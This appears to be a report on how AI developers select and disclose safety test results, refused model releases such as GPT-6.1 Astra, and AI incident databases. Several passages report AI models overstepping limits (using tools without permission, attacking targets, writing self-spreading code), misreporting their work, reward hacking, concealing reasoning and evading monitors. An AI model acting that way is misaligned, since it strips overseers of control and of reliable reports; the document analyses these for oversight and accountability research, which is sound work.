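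The overall score is a poor guide to safety results because it covers 15 areas, including training data and access to the model. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* reports more specifically that xAI and Midjourney shared no information about their models' risks or the steps they took to reduce them. It concludes that disclosure depends mainly on how much each company chooses to value it, and less on industry-wide incentives. Companies would not differ this much if customers reliably penalized them for not disclosing, as customers do in the simplest economic models.

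The index also looks at only one flagship model per company. Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025) lists them, including o3 for OpenAI, Claude 4 for Anthropic and Grok 3 for xAI. A company could score well by documenting its flagship thoroughly and publishing nothing about its other models, whereas SemiAnalysis would record that company as publishing little. Any difference between the American grades and the Chinese 3.6% would therefore reflect the two methods as much as the two countries. Within the index, seven companies submitted their own reports, while the research team wrote the reports on the other six, including Anthropic and xAI. A company may be able to point to details that an outsider would miss.

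The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) deals more directly with safety and has separate grading sheets for risk assessment and information sharing. Its company survey has six questions about outside testing before release and three about internal deployment. A survey can reveal practices that a company has never published, but only if the company answers accurately.

*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) examined whether published scores are usable, covering 5,816 models, 635 benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) and about 102,000 results. For 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and scoring rule, the report lacked at least one basic detail needed to repeat the test, such as the prompt format or the sampling settings. Developers' reports on their own models left out the most. In paired reports from developers and outsiders, the outsiders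 gave 16.6% of these details and the developers gave none.

Outsiders can seldom fill in the missing details by comparing sources, because only one party had reported a result for 98.2% of the pairs of model and benchmark in the audit. Where several organisations had reported on the same measure, their scores differed by more than the audit's 5% threshold in about half the cases. The audit covers every kind of benchmark, including mathematics and coding, and relies partly on a database filled in by volunteers, so some results that appear to be missing may have been published but not entered. Still, the findings would be completely different for safety tests only if developers reported those tests much more carefully than others.

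### From ten checkpoints to one number

Before publishing a safety result, a developer makes at least five choices: which model to report on, which checkpoint to test, which tests to run, which elicitation settings to use and which threshold to apply. Each choice can make the model look safer than it is, even if the developer does not intend to mislead.

Developers can influence which safety results are published by choosing which models to submit for testing. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* describes an assessment by CAICT, a Chinese state-linked research institute, for which companies register their own models. CAICT then issues certificates and publicises the results. A company can leave out a model it expects to do poorly, and a model that a developer has refused to release will normally be missing too.

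Selection among checkpoints is harder to notice. Suppose a developer has ten checkpoints, and each one gives a harmful answer to 10% of a certain kind of request. The developer tests each checkpoint on its own set of 225 prompts. With so few prompts, each measurement has a standard error of 2 percentage points, meaning that most of the results will fall between 8% and 12% by chance alone. The lowest of ten such measurements comes out about 1.54 standard errors below the true figure on average:

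10 − 1.54 × 2 ≈ 6.9%

The developer can publish a harmful-answer rate of 6.9% without changing any answers, but a customer who uses that checkpoint will still get harmful answers 10% of the time. If the company's policy allowed release at a measured rate of 7% or lower, the checkpoint would qualify.

| Checkpoints tested | Best measured rate, on average | Chance that at least one passes |
|---|---|---|
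| 1 | 10.0% | 7% |
| 2 | 8.9% | 13% |
| 5 | 7.7% | 29% |
| 10 | 6.9% | 50% |
| 20 | 6.3% | 75% |

If a developer had 20 equally bad checkpoints, at least one would probably pass. Larger tests reduce the problem. With 900 prompts per checkpoint, the standard error halves and the best of ten averages 8.5%. Using the same prompts for every checkpoint also helps, because an unusually easy set then makes them all look better, which leaves the developer less variation to choose from.

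Companies have reported tests of general ability selectively. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) cites the *Leaderboard Illusion* study (Singh and colleagues, 2025) for evidence that companies sometimes tested several variants of a model to fit particular benchmarks. It also cites a case of companies comparing their models with rivals' outdated scores. The paper treats similar selection in safety testing as something that might happen in future. These cases show that developers have had the means and motive to select safety scores, but not that they have done so.

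Since then, outsiders have begun to publish more safety tests of their own. Gray Swan, an AI safety startup, has launched a tracker covering 17 benchmarks, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*. Gray Swan says it pays for the public evaluations itself and controls the findings. A developer cannot remove a bad score from such a tracker. However, the tracker covers only models that outsiders can use, and it does not show what the developer found before release.

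The tracker also illustrates how much the choice of test can matter. Google's Gemini 4 Argon did best of all on prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads. These attacks succeeded 2.3% of the time. But on a test of reward hacking, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash exploited loopholes to score well without doing the task in 62.8% of cases, compared with 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. A company with results like Google's could give a good or bad impression of its models, depending on which of these accurate figures it published.

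Organizations other than developers also publish only some of their test results. ChinAI's *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)* notes that the CAICT safety benchmark included topics such as "appeal for power" and "inclination for anti-humanity". The May 2025 update left out these more alarming topics and reported only on hallucination, the tendency of models to make things up. CAICT was not withholding all bad results, since it reported that all fifteen models hallucinated more than 10% of the time.

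A developer can also change a test. OpenAI's report on o3 used a version of ProtocolQA, a biology benchmark, with open-ended questions instead of multiple choice. OpenAI wanted a harder and more realistic test, which is a good reason for the change. McCaslin and colleagues point out that outsiders can follow such changes only if the developer documents them well.

A test's settings can matter as much as the test itself. The 2.3% for prompt injection is the chance that at least one of 15 attacks succeeded. On the same benchmark, the figure for the worst model, Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, was 94.3%. If the attacks were independent and equally likely to work, that would correspond to about 17% per attack. A report could therefore give either 17% or 94% for the same behaviour, and the second figure is more relevant when an attacker can keep trying.

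McCaslin and colleagues note that some reports give results only for a model with its safeguards switched on. These results make the model seem less dangerous than it would be if somebody jailbroke it.

Even a report that includes every score will not reveal whether the developer chose its threshold after seeing the results, for example by setting a limit of 7% after measuring 6.9%.

### What an auditor can detect

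The obvious remedy is to let outsiders inspect the model. *Adversarial Multiplicity* (Chou, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) examines how much that would help. Its experiments tested prediction models, such as those that estimate whether a borrower will repay a loan, but not chatbots. Its figures therefore do not apply to system cards, though some of its reasoning does.

Many prediction models can be almost equally accurate overall and still disagree about particular people. A company that wants a certain answer can exploit this in two ways. It can train many reasonable models and keep one that gives that answer, which Chou and colleagues call soft manipulation. Or it can train one model and then edit the numbers inside it, which they call hard manipulation.

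To measure the first kind, the researchers trained about 2,400 to 2,800 models on each of four public datasets, varying the type of model, the settings and the treatment of the data. They then counted how many people's decisions they could reverse by switching from an honestly chosen model to one at most 1% worse on a standard measure of error. They repeated the count after requiring the models to pass further checks of accuracy and of fairness between groups.

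| People in the dataset | Decisions they could reverse | After the further checks |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants for home-equity credit | 12.8% | 9.3% |
| Criminal defendants in Florida | 38.4% | 22.9% |
| Adults in the US census | 4.6% | 3.4% |
| Loan applicants at a German bank | 48.5% | 35.0% |

The further checks helped, but many decisions could still be reversed. Editing was even more powerful and could reverse any individual decision in the data used for scoring, with one exception, while staying within the same 1%.

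A safety result is an average over many prompts, so an experiment on an average is more relevant. Chou and colleagues estimated how much of the risk of extreme wildfire growth in California was due to climate change. The honestly chosen model gave 32%. By searching among models of similar accuracy, they could get estimates from −11% to 48%. Even with the further checks, they could get an estimate as low as 1%, which would help a company being sued over its emissions.

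They then worked out which kinds of manipulation an auditor could catch.

| What the auditor receives | Edited model | Model chosen from many |
|---|---|---|
| Documentation and outputs | Not caught | Not caught |
| The ability to query the model as well | Not caught | Not caught |
| Training data and code as well | Caught | Not caught |
| A pre-registered plan as well | Caught | Caught |

Documentation fails because a company can describe its search in broad terms, such as "model selection", without lying. Queries fail because the chosen model answers them consistently. Access to the code and data exposes an edited model, since rerunning the code produces the original. But if the company picked its model from hundreds, an auditor who repeats the training with the disclosed code and data will get the same model and find nothing wrong. Only the plan shows which models the company had said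 it would consider. The table is based on reasoning about what each kind of access can reveal, not on a trial of real auditors, and it assumes that companies avoid outright lies for fear of punishment.

An auditor of a chatbot would do a little better than the second row suggests. In the ten-checkpoint example, the 6.9% was luck, so an auditor who ran new prompts would get about 10% on average and see that the developer's number looked too good, even if the auditor could not say why. New prompts would help much less if the developer had chosen the tests, because a model that does well on prompt injection will also do well on new prompts of that kind, and the auditor would have to think of asking about reward hacking.

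Existing rules rarely require what the last row describes. Chou and colleagues reviewed 54 laws, regulations, guidance documents and standards, along with 11 court rulings, in fields such as hiring, credit and forensic DNA. The rules in every field required some documentation, and in most fields they allowed someone to request or order the release of code or data. No field required pre-registration, although some researchers do it voluntarily.

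### Pre-registering a release test

Chou and colleagues recommend pre-registration for one-off analyses, such as a DNA test for a trial. They doubt that it suits products in constant use, because companies keep updating the models and may change their purpose. For these products, they recommend that companies keep dated versions, so that a customer who disputes a decision can have it checked against the version that made it.

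A chatbot changes constantly too, but the decision to release it concerns one checkpoint on one day. That is close enough to a one-off analysis for a developer to pre-register the final test without pre-registering the rest of development. The plan would contain the items Kaur recommends, such as the harms to test for and the result that will decide the release. It would also need to state how the developer will choose the checkpoint, how many times it will run each test, and how much effort it will put into elicitation. If the developer later switched checkpoints, it would add a dated amendment and leave the original plan unchanged.

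Registering a checkpoint before its final test would still let a developer look for its best one, which is part of making a good model. Suppose ten checkpoints have true failure rates that average 10% with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, and the measurement error also has a standard deviation of 2 points. The checkpoint with the lowest score will measure about 5.6% on average, but its true rate will average about 7.8%. The developer has found a better model, but reporting the 5.6% would exaggerate the improvement. If the developer registers that checkpoint and tests it once more with new prompts, the result will average 7.8%, which reflects the real improvement without the lucky measurement error.

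The new prompts are essential because a developer could otherwise run the test in private, see that the model passes, register a plan and run the same test again. Registering the plan with an outside body would not expose this, but letting that body hold the prompts until after registration would make it much harder. Developers could also register ten plans and report on one, so the registry would have to keep unfinished entries visible. Clinical trial registries do that, and many of their entries still have no results.

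### What the reporting standards ask

McCaslin and colleagues designed STREAM, a standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological capabilities, after consulting 23 experts from governments, universities, civil society and AI companies. It measures how clearly a developer reports a test, not the quality of the test. Several of its questions bear on which results developers choose to publish. They cover the exact model version tested, the safeguards active, how testers elicited the model's abilities, the number of runs and the results under alternative conditions. They also cover what result would "rule in" or "rule out" a dangerous capability, what evidence would prove the developer's conclusion wrong, and whether the developer pre-registered that condition.

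But the summary checklist has no item that plainly covers the tests or checkpoints a developer left out. The developer with ten equally bad checkpoints could accurately name the one it reported, describe the safeguards and settings, and give a 95% range of about 3% to 11% around its score of 6.9%. A reader would see a careful report on one checkpoint and have no reason to suspect that nine others existed. If the developer answered no to the pre-registration question, the reader would at least know that selection was possible.

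A detailed report might help someone build a weapon, so STREAM lets developers leave out sensitive details if they give them to an independent third party, such as a government AI institute, and print a statement from that party in the report. In the same way, the third party could confirm how many tests a developer omitted and whether any contradicted the published conclusion, without describing the content of those tests.

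For Evaluation Cards, Reuel and colleagues reviewed 52 papers on evaluation practice and developed a framework that includes pre-registration, pilot tests, and checks for gaming and for models that recognise a test. Their public platform leaves out decisions made before and during a test, such as commitments to a plan and pilot runs, and relies on separate registries to record them. They reasoned that evaluators would not fill in fields for information that nobody normally publishes, and that earlier reporting tools had failed to catch on for that reason. The platform is practical because it can assemble cards from existing sources, but this also means that it inherits any selection in what those sources report.

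The audit of 102,000 results gives the best indication of whether developers comply, and it is discouraging. Developers had supplied none of the basic details in the paired reports, and the typical benchmark had documentation for only 10.7% of the fields that the platform checks. The audit did not grade anyone against STREAM, and a system card may contain details that never reach the database. But developers that omit prompt formats and sampling settings, which are easy to report and rarely embarrassing, are unlikely to volunteer a list of abandoned tests.

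### Are early results too noisy to publish?

Developers have a reasonable objection to publishing every safety result. An early checkpoint may not have had any safety training, so its failures are weak evidence of how the released model will behave. Exploratory tests also produce false alarms. If staff try 20 quick tests, each with a 5% chance of showing a danger that isn't there, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%. A journalist who found one of these false alarms in a public file could write a frightening and mistaken story.

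The objection is right about raw results, but it does not justify publishing only the best ones. Noise distorts results most when someone selects among them. In the ten-checkpoint example, each measurement is off by about 2 points, and choosing the lowest gives a result that is 3 points too low on average. The average of all ten has a standard error of only 0.6 points, so it would nearly always fall between 9% and 11%. A reader who had all ten results could therefore make a much more accurate estimate. If training had steadily improved the model, averaging would be wrong, but the developer could show the results in order instead.

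Readers can benefit without seeing every result. If the developer says it reported the best of ten and gives the standard error, a reader who suspects the ten are equally good can add the 3 points back. A report could state the number and purpose of exploratory tests, without scores, and give full results for the final test of the model the developer means to release. Developers would also have less reason to avoid testing than if they had to publish every score.

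A developer could call any test exploratory after it went badly. Pre-registering the final test partly prevents this, because the developer can't relabel a test it has already named as decisive. For other tests, the decision to report a result should depend more on how the developer used it than on how formal the test was. If a quick test led staff to postpone a launch or add a safeguard, the people in charge took the result seriously, and the developer should report it.

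## AI releases that were refused, delayed or withdrawn

OpenAI planned to release its GPT-6.1 Astra model in ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex in October 2026, but called off the launch in late September because the model had done badly in internal safety tests. Developers rarely acknowledge a refusal this openly. OpenAI named the model and gave reasons, but did not say how the model had scored or what score it needed for release.

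### The refusal of GPT-6.1 Astra

*The Wall Street Journal* broke the news of the refusal on Monday 28 September, and OpenAI confirmed it later that day, according to *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026). OpenAI might have announced the decision anyway, since it was holding a developer conference the next day and people would have noticed that the model was missing.

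In CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*, Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, says the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within what the user had authorised or for how it reported its work to the user.

Other outlets relayed further details from the *Journal*. The model used external tools and services without asking permission and misinformed testers about what it had and had not done, according to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* adds that the model sometimes relied on such tools when doing so was unsafe. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that the model was also more deceptive than its predecessor.

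The two faults are worse together. Suppose a user asks an AI agent to fix a bug, and the agent also changes the settings on a shared server. The user can reverse the change if the agent reports it, but otherwise may not find out until something breaks.

The model had improved in another respect. Jain said it was less "lazy" than earlier models, meaning it was less likely to give up when a task became difficult, and described a trade-off between persistence and staying within scope. A more persistent model may continue with a task when it should have stopped to ask. The decision not to release the model was therefore a judgement about how much overstepping to accept in exchange for persistence, and another developer could have released it on the same results.

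The refusal applied to customers but may not have applied to OpenAI's own staff. Jain said OpenAI wants its models to be safe inside the company too, but has an "extremely high bar" for the ones it ships to users. ITPro's *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries* notes that OpenAI did not say whether it would keep testing the model internally. Engadget reports that the company planned to look for the root cause, train with rewards for the correct behaviour, and build later versions of GPT-6 on the same base model.

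Engadget reported that OpenAI had cancelled the release, while CBS News said it was holding off and Mint said it had paused. Only the first implies that the model would not be released later, and in November OpenAI had still not decided whether it would be.

It is also unclear who at OpenAI made the decision. In its November post on managing risk, OpenAI wrote that its safety determinations "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group and overseen by a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. That wording does not establish whether either body considered GPT-6.1 Astra before Jain spoke to the press.

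### The missing scores

Jain's statement, as quoted in the press, included no scores, test names or pass mark. Fazl Barez, who leads an AI governance programme at Oxford, pointed out in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out* that OpenAI had not publicly explained what it meant by scope and authorisation, so he had to offer his own interpretation. Andrea Baronchelli, a professor at City St George's, University of London, thought OpenAI was right to withhold the model but said the information released did not show how likely it was to cause harm.

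Almost nothing is public about how the rejected GPT-6.1 Astra behaved, but OpenAI had published a detailed account of its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, which it released on 3 September. The alignment chapter of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes tests in both areas where GPT-6.1 Astra later fell short, obeying restrictions and being honest with users. The tests of obeying restrictions include whether the model respects warnings and whether it declines to exploit a honeypot, a tempting opportunity that testers have planted. The honesty tests include one on deception about coding work and one with a broken search tool. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol in a simulation using more than 54,000 of the company's own coding tasks.

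The standard for release is hard to infer even from the model that was accepted, because the evidence about it conflicts. OpenAI concluded in its overview that GPT-6 Astra was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its authorised scope. On the day the refusal became public, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published a report with contrary findings. *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026) describes how, in AISI's simulations, GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks at a higher rate than earlier OpenAI models and created fake identities to deceive software developers.

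Both findings can be right because the tests were different. The model often appeared to detect that it was in a simulation, which makes the AISI result harder to interpret, though AISI's Robert Kirk remained concerned because the model attacked even targets it had described as real. If OpenAI judged GPT-6.1 Astra against GPT-6 Astra, readers need GPT-6 Astra's results on the deciding tests, because the new model might have been slightly or dramatically worse than the one already on sale.

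### Whether GPT-6.2 Astra took the same tests

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, and its safety documents cover at least one of the two areas. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on 17 November, has a section called "Blocker Deception", which, judging by its name, covers a test of whether a model admits that something blocked its work. thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes OpenAI as reporting that GPT-6.2 Astra and the smaller GPT-6.2 Sol did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, "but were more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting their work".

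OpenAI never named the tests that GPT-6.1 Astra failed, so nobody outside the company can establish whether these are the ones. One clue is that the September card lists a test called "Coding Deception", while OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), published nine days after the refusal, lists "Blocker Deception" in the same place in its contents. OpenAI may have developed the test, or renamed an old one, because of what went wrong with GPT-6.1 Astra, but it may also have been planning the change for months.

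OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* compares the new Sol with GPT-6.1 Sol, the previous version, but its headline comparisons for the new Astra use GPT-6 Astra, which is two versions back. This is natural in a launch post, since customers never had GPT-6.1 Astra, but a comparison with that refused model would be the most useful one for understanding the refusal.

Suppose GPT-6 Astra omitted a known obstacle in 4% of tasks and GPT-6.2 Astra did so in 6%. If the figure for GPT-6.1 Astra was 15%, OpenAI fixed most of the problem in seven weeks. If it was 7%, OpenAI released a model nearly as bad on this measure as the one it had refused. The published statements are consistent with both possibilities, and also with OpenAI having stopped GPT-6.1 Astra over a different and more serious kind of misreporting.

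A better score would not have settled the argument either. Barez warned in September that training a model to do better on the tests that revealed a problem does not necessarily solve the underlying problem, and asked for evidence that the improvement holds outside those tests. OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than GPT-6 Astra of recognising tests, and was better at evading monitoring of its reasoning in some tests. thezvi expects tests to become more misleading as models improve, so he concludes that merely similar alignment scores mean OpenAI is losing ground.

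### Six cases compared

Five earlier cases show how differently these decisions can reach the public.

| Case | Outcome | Who decided | Stated reason | Evidence published | First public source | Later fate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o update, April 2025 | Withdrawn after release | OpenAI | Excessive flattery and agreement | Two posts explaining the mistake | Complaints from users | OpenAI restored an earlier version within days |
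| Early Claude Opus 4 checkpoint, May 2025 | Outside tester advised against release | Anthropic, on advice from Apollo Research | Scheming and deception in tests | Summary of Apollo's findings | System card for the finished model | Anthropic released a later version |
| OpenAI's open-weight model, July 2025 | Delayed | OpenAI | Need for more safety tests | None at first; test results on release | Post by Sam Altman | Released in August 2025 |
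| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Restricted to approved organisations | Anthropic | Ability to find and exploit software flaws | System card | Anthropic's announcement | No general release of the preview |
| Claude Fable 5, June 2026 | Suspended after release | US government | Export controls | No standard that the model had failed | Loss of access, visible to customers | Returned in July with more safeguards |
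| GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | Refused before release | OpenAI | Exceeding its authority and misreporting its work | Statement without scores | *The Wall Street Journal* | Unreleased; OpenAI planned to reuse the base model |

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o on 25 April 2025 and began to withdraw it three days later. In a post on 2 May, it admitted that some of its expert testers had felt before launch that the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI went ahead despite these doubts because the automated tests looked good and users in a small trial seemed to like the new version. None of its launch tests specifically measured sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users and agree with them. OpenAI would probably not have disclosed the testers' doubts if the update had been a little less annoying.

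Anthropic gave a much fuller account of the early Claude Opus 4 checkpoint. Apollo advised against releasing it internally or externally because it schemed and deceived more readily than other models Apollo had studied. In Apollo's tests, the checkpoint tried to write self-spreading code, forged legal documents and left hidden notes for later copies of itself, though Apollo thought these attempts would probably have failed in practice. Anthropic reported all this alongside a finished model in which it said it had dealt with the problem, much as the FDA's first batch of letters disclosed failures that had been followed by successes.

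On 11 July 2025, Altman postponed the release of OpenAI's open-weight model, whose parameters anyone would be able to download. He said the company was being cautious because it could not withdraw the model once it was out. OpenAI released it 25 days later, with a paper on an experiment in which staff had trained the model to be as dangerous as they could make it in biology and cybersecurity. The paper concluded that even this version did not reach the High threshold. The published evidence does not show what OpenAI would have released without the delay.

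Claude Mythos Preview was withheld from most people and released to a few. OpenAI later took a similar approach with part of GPT-6 Astra. During testing, the model found two previously unknown software vulnerabilities and chained them together, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). OpenAI released the model generally but planned to give its advanced cybersecurity functions first to a group of testers, and then to more defenders through a programme called Daybreak Blue. In November it tightened access again, planning to offer GPT-6.2 Astra with reduced cybersecurity refusals only to a smaller group that it had separately approved. Recording GPT-6 Astra simply as "released" would omit these restrictions.

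The six cases are not a fair sample of the releases developers refuse, because each decision was either hard to hide or easy to present alongside a product. Customers were already using GPT-4o and Claude Fable 5. Altman had publicly promised the open-weight model, and OpenAI had scheduled GPT-6.1 Astra for the following month. Anthropic disclosed the Opus 4 checkpoint as part of a launch. A model that failed early in training, before anyone outside the company knew about it, would be very unlikely to appear in the table.

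### Safety, commercial and government reasons

The stated reason for refusing GPT-6.1 Astra was safety, but OpenAI would have had a commercial motive to fix it even if nobody had worried about catastrophe, because an agent that exceeds its instructions and misreports its work is a poor product. The company was also under legal pressure. Engadget reports that Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, had asked a state court to stop it from training new models without independent oversight.

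The best evidence that OpenAI meant what it said is that the refusal was bad for its business. Jackson observes that it came just before the developer conference and that some users promised to switch to Anthropic. He expects sceptics to call the announcement a publicity stunt, but points out that investors had been reacting badly to talk of unsafe models. This makes a stunt less likely, though OpenAI may still have wanted to avoid another scandal after its models broke into other organisations' systems that summer.

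The reason given for a single delay can also change. When Altman first postponed the open-weight model in June 2025, he said the research team had done something unexpected and needed more time. He did not cite safety testing until July. If a list recorded this as one delay with its final reason, readers would attribute all of it to safety.

In the GPT-4o case, OpenAI went ahead with the release partly because it gave more weight to commercial evidence, in the form of users' approval in the trial, than to its experts' unease. It withdrew the model after a public backlash, so its concern for users is hard to separate from its concern for the product. OpenAI did later describe sycophancy as a safety issue, because a model that validates everything a user says may encourage risky behaviour or worsen emotional distress.

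The suspension of Claude Fable 5 belongs in a separate category because the government imposed it. It is not evidence that Anthropic's review was careful, and might suggest the opposite if the government found a danger that the company missed. However, the stated reason, "export controls", describes the legal tool the government used, not any fault it found. Counting both Fable 5 and GPT-6.1 Astra as safety refusals would mean treating an unexplained order as a test result.

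Jackson thinks OpenAI made the right decision on Astra but finds it "incredibly worrying" that the decision was OpenAI's, because competition gives every developer a reason to release and a rival might take advantage of a cautious company's delay. He wants governments to assess models and decide whether they are safe enough. The Fable 5 episode shows that a government's decision can be just as opaque as a company's, so giving governments the decision would not by itself produce a public explanation.

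### Staff concerns about unreleased models

On 24 November 2026 Axios reported that some employees at OpenAI and Anthropic were alarmed by models the public had never seen. According to Business Today's summary, the report relied on more than two dozen unnamed people familiar with internal discussions. Some employees thought the problems could still be fixed, while others believed the companies should stop training new models.

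According to these accounts, the unreleased models are far more capable than the ones on sale, and researchers have not found reliable ways to control them in internal tests. The employees described models that get around safety restrictions to earn higher scores in training, and others that conceal or misrepresent their reasoning. Some staff also feared that executives would put commercial interests ahead of safety.

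An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company had introduced additional safety requirements that could slow future releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal does not automatically make it safe, and that the company may slow or hold back releases even at a commercial cost. It also disclosed that it had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for a recent model to strengthen security.

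Two dozen sources is a lot for a story about secret projects and makes outright invention unlikely. It does not show how common the worries are, because the two companies employ thousands of people, those most worried may be the most willing to talk to a reporter, and Business Today's summary does not give the number of sources who held each view. An employee who distrusts management may also mistake an ordinary delay for concealment.

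Published documents support some of the claims better than others. OpenAI reported in September that GPT-6 Astra was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to include incriminating information in its written reasoning, and that it could sometimes evade monitors when testers told it to. This supports the concern about concealed reasoning, at least for released models under adversarial conditions. The two companies have also credited unreleased models with striking mathematical results. There is no comparable evidence about executives' motives, and no way to check whether the unreleased models are as hard to control as the employees claim.

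A list of refused releases would omit decisions like the one Anthropic disclosed, because the company acted before it had a finished model to refuse. Similarly, OpenAI reported in August 2026 that a significant number of training and testing jobs involving Astra remained on hold until staff could move them to more secure systems. Such pauses may do more for safety than a refusal at the end of development, since a model can cause harm during training.

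### Cancelled government algorithms

Joanna Redden and colleagues tried to compile a similar list for a different technology in *Automating Public Services* (2022). They identified 61 automated systems that public bodies in Australia, Canada, Europe, New Zealand and the United States had paused or cancelled, including systems that flagged possible welfare fraud, assessed risks to children and predicted crime. They had no official register to work from, so they gathered cases from news coverage, public documents, freedom of information requests and interviews.

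They found that agencies dropped systems for several reasons, often in combination. Some systems did not work well enough to keep. Others ended after lawsuits, critical journalism or protests, frequently over privacy or discrimination. In 2020, for example, a court in The Hague stopped SyRI, which combined data from many Dutch government agencies to identify people who might be committing fraud. The court ruled that SyRI violated the right to private life, partly because nobody outside the government could verify how it worked.

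The method probably exaggerates the role of public conflict. A court case leaves behind a judgment and newspaper articles, but an agency that quietly drops a disappointing pilot may leave no record that a researcher can find. Calculating a cancellation rate from the 61 cases would also require knowing how many systems governments had tried.

*The Fall of an Algorithm* (Johnson et al., 2024) studies 40 cases in which organisations abandoned algorithms because of harm or possible harm. It describes a six-stage process: discovery, diagnosis, dissemination, dialogue, decision and death. Campaigns can go back and forth between the stages, but somebody has to discover a problem first. People affected by a government system may notice that it has cut off their benefits, but nobody outside the company can notice a fault in an unreleased AI model.

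Australia's Robodebt scheme averaged people's annual income to estimate what they had earned each fortnight, and demanded repayment of welfare benefits on that basis. In 2023, a Royal Commission with the power to compel evidence reported that government lawyers had advised in 2014, before the scheme began, that this averaging did not accord with the law. The government still ran the scheme for years. A record limited to cancellations would have dated the failure to the end of the scheme and omitted the 2014 legal advice.

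In this government case, as with the expert doubts about GPT-4o, the people in charge received warnings and did not act on them. The consequences here were much worse. The reasons an agency or company gives when it finally withdraws a system may be poor evidence of when it first knew of the problem.

### Why a count of refusals misleads

Developers can't be reliably ranked by how many models they have refused to release. A high number might reflect a strict review or a company that builds many dangerous models, and a low number is equally ambiguous.

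Suppose two developers each consider ten models for release, and four of each developer's models are unsafe. The first has a strong review that catches 80% of unsafe models, and the second has a weak review that catches 20%. If neither refuses any safe models, the first will on average refuse 3.2 models and release 0.8 unsafe ones, while the second will refuse 0.8 and release 3.2 unsafe ones.

A reader who saw only the list of refusals would think the more careful developer had four times as many failures. The weak review also has a 41% chance of catching nothing (0.8⁴ ≈ 0.41), which would leave its developer with no refusals on record.

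The count is also an unreliable sign of strictness. The next table adds a developer with only one unsafe model and a developer whose weak review also wrongly rejects 40% of safe models.

| Developer's review | Unsafe models out of ten | Refusals, on average | Unsafe models released, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 4 | 3.2 | 0.8 |
| Weak | 4 | 0.8 | 3.2 |
| Strong, with fewer unsafe models | 1 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
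| Weak, and often wrong about safe models | 4 | 3.2 | 3.2 |

A developer that refuses an average of 0.8 models may release an average of either 0.2 or 3.2 unsafe ones, a sixteenfold difference. A developer that refuses an average of 3.2 may release either 0.8 or 3.2 unsafe ones. All four developers considered ten models, so knowing that total does not help. Readers would also need to know how many of the ten were unsafe and how many of those the review caught.

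Selective disclosure makes the comparison even less reliable. If the developer with the strong review and four unsafe models announced only a quarter of its refusals, the public would see an average of 0.8 refusals, the same as for a developer with a weak review that announced all of its refusals. The single acknowledged refusal of GPT-6.1 Astra therefore cannot show whether OpenAI is more or less careful than Anthropic or Google.

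Outsiders could learn more by giving each developer's reviewers ten models known to be unsafe, as in the positive controls that Kaur recommends. A review that catches 80% of unsafe models would have a 97% chance of catching at least six of the ten, and a review that catches 20% would have a 97% chance of catching at most four. This test would distinguish the two reviews better than years of refusal announcements, provided that the ten models resembled the real dangers and the reviewers could not tell which models were planted.

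## What AI incident records capture and what they miss

If a deployment review wrongly approves a model, the mistake may later show up as an incident. Two public lists are meant to collect AI incidents from around the world. A nonprofit runs the AI Incident Database, and the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, runs a monitor. Both get most of their cases from the news. They are a good way to learn what can go wrong with AI, but not how often it does, and they leave out nearly everything that appears only in a developer's own tests.

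### How the two lists work

*Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) sets out the editors' rules for the first list. It defines an incident as an alleged event in which an AI system is implicated in harm, or near harm, to people, property or the environment. The event is "alleged" because the editors do not investigate whether a report is true. They check that it describes a specific event (not a general complaint about a product), an identifiable AI system and a real consequence, and that at least one adequate source supports it. They also ask whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the AI.

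The OECD uses software to find and classify AI incidents. According to its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a news service processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups them into events. Language models then sort the AI-related events into incidents, which caused harm; hazards, which plausibly could have caused harm; and everything else. Another model compares each new case with the ten most similar ones already in the monitor to determine whether to merge them.

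| | AI Incident Database | OECD monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Who finds cases | Editors and members of the public | Software that scans the news |
| Who classifies them | Editors | Language models |
| What qualifies | Harm and near harm | Harm and plausible future harm |
| Later news about the same case | Editors add it to the existing record | The monitor adds it for four days, after which it may become a new entry |
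| Size in late 2026 | Highest incident number 1,828 (mid-November) | About 19,565 incidents and hazards (early December) |

The rules on merging strongly affect the totals. If a robotaxi blocks an ambulance in March and a regulator opens an investigation in June, the database's editors would add the June news to the March record, while the OECD's software might create a second entry.

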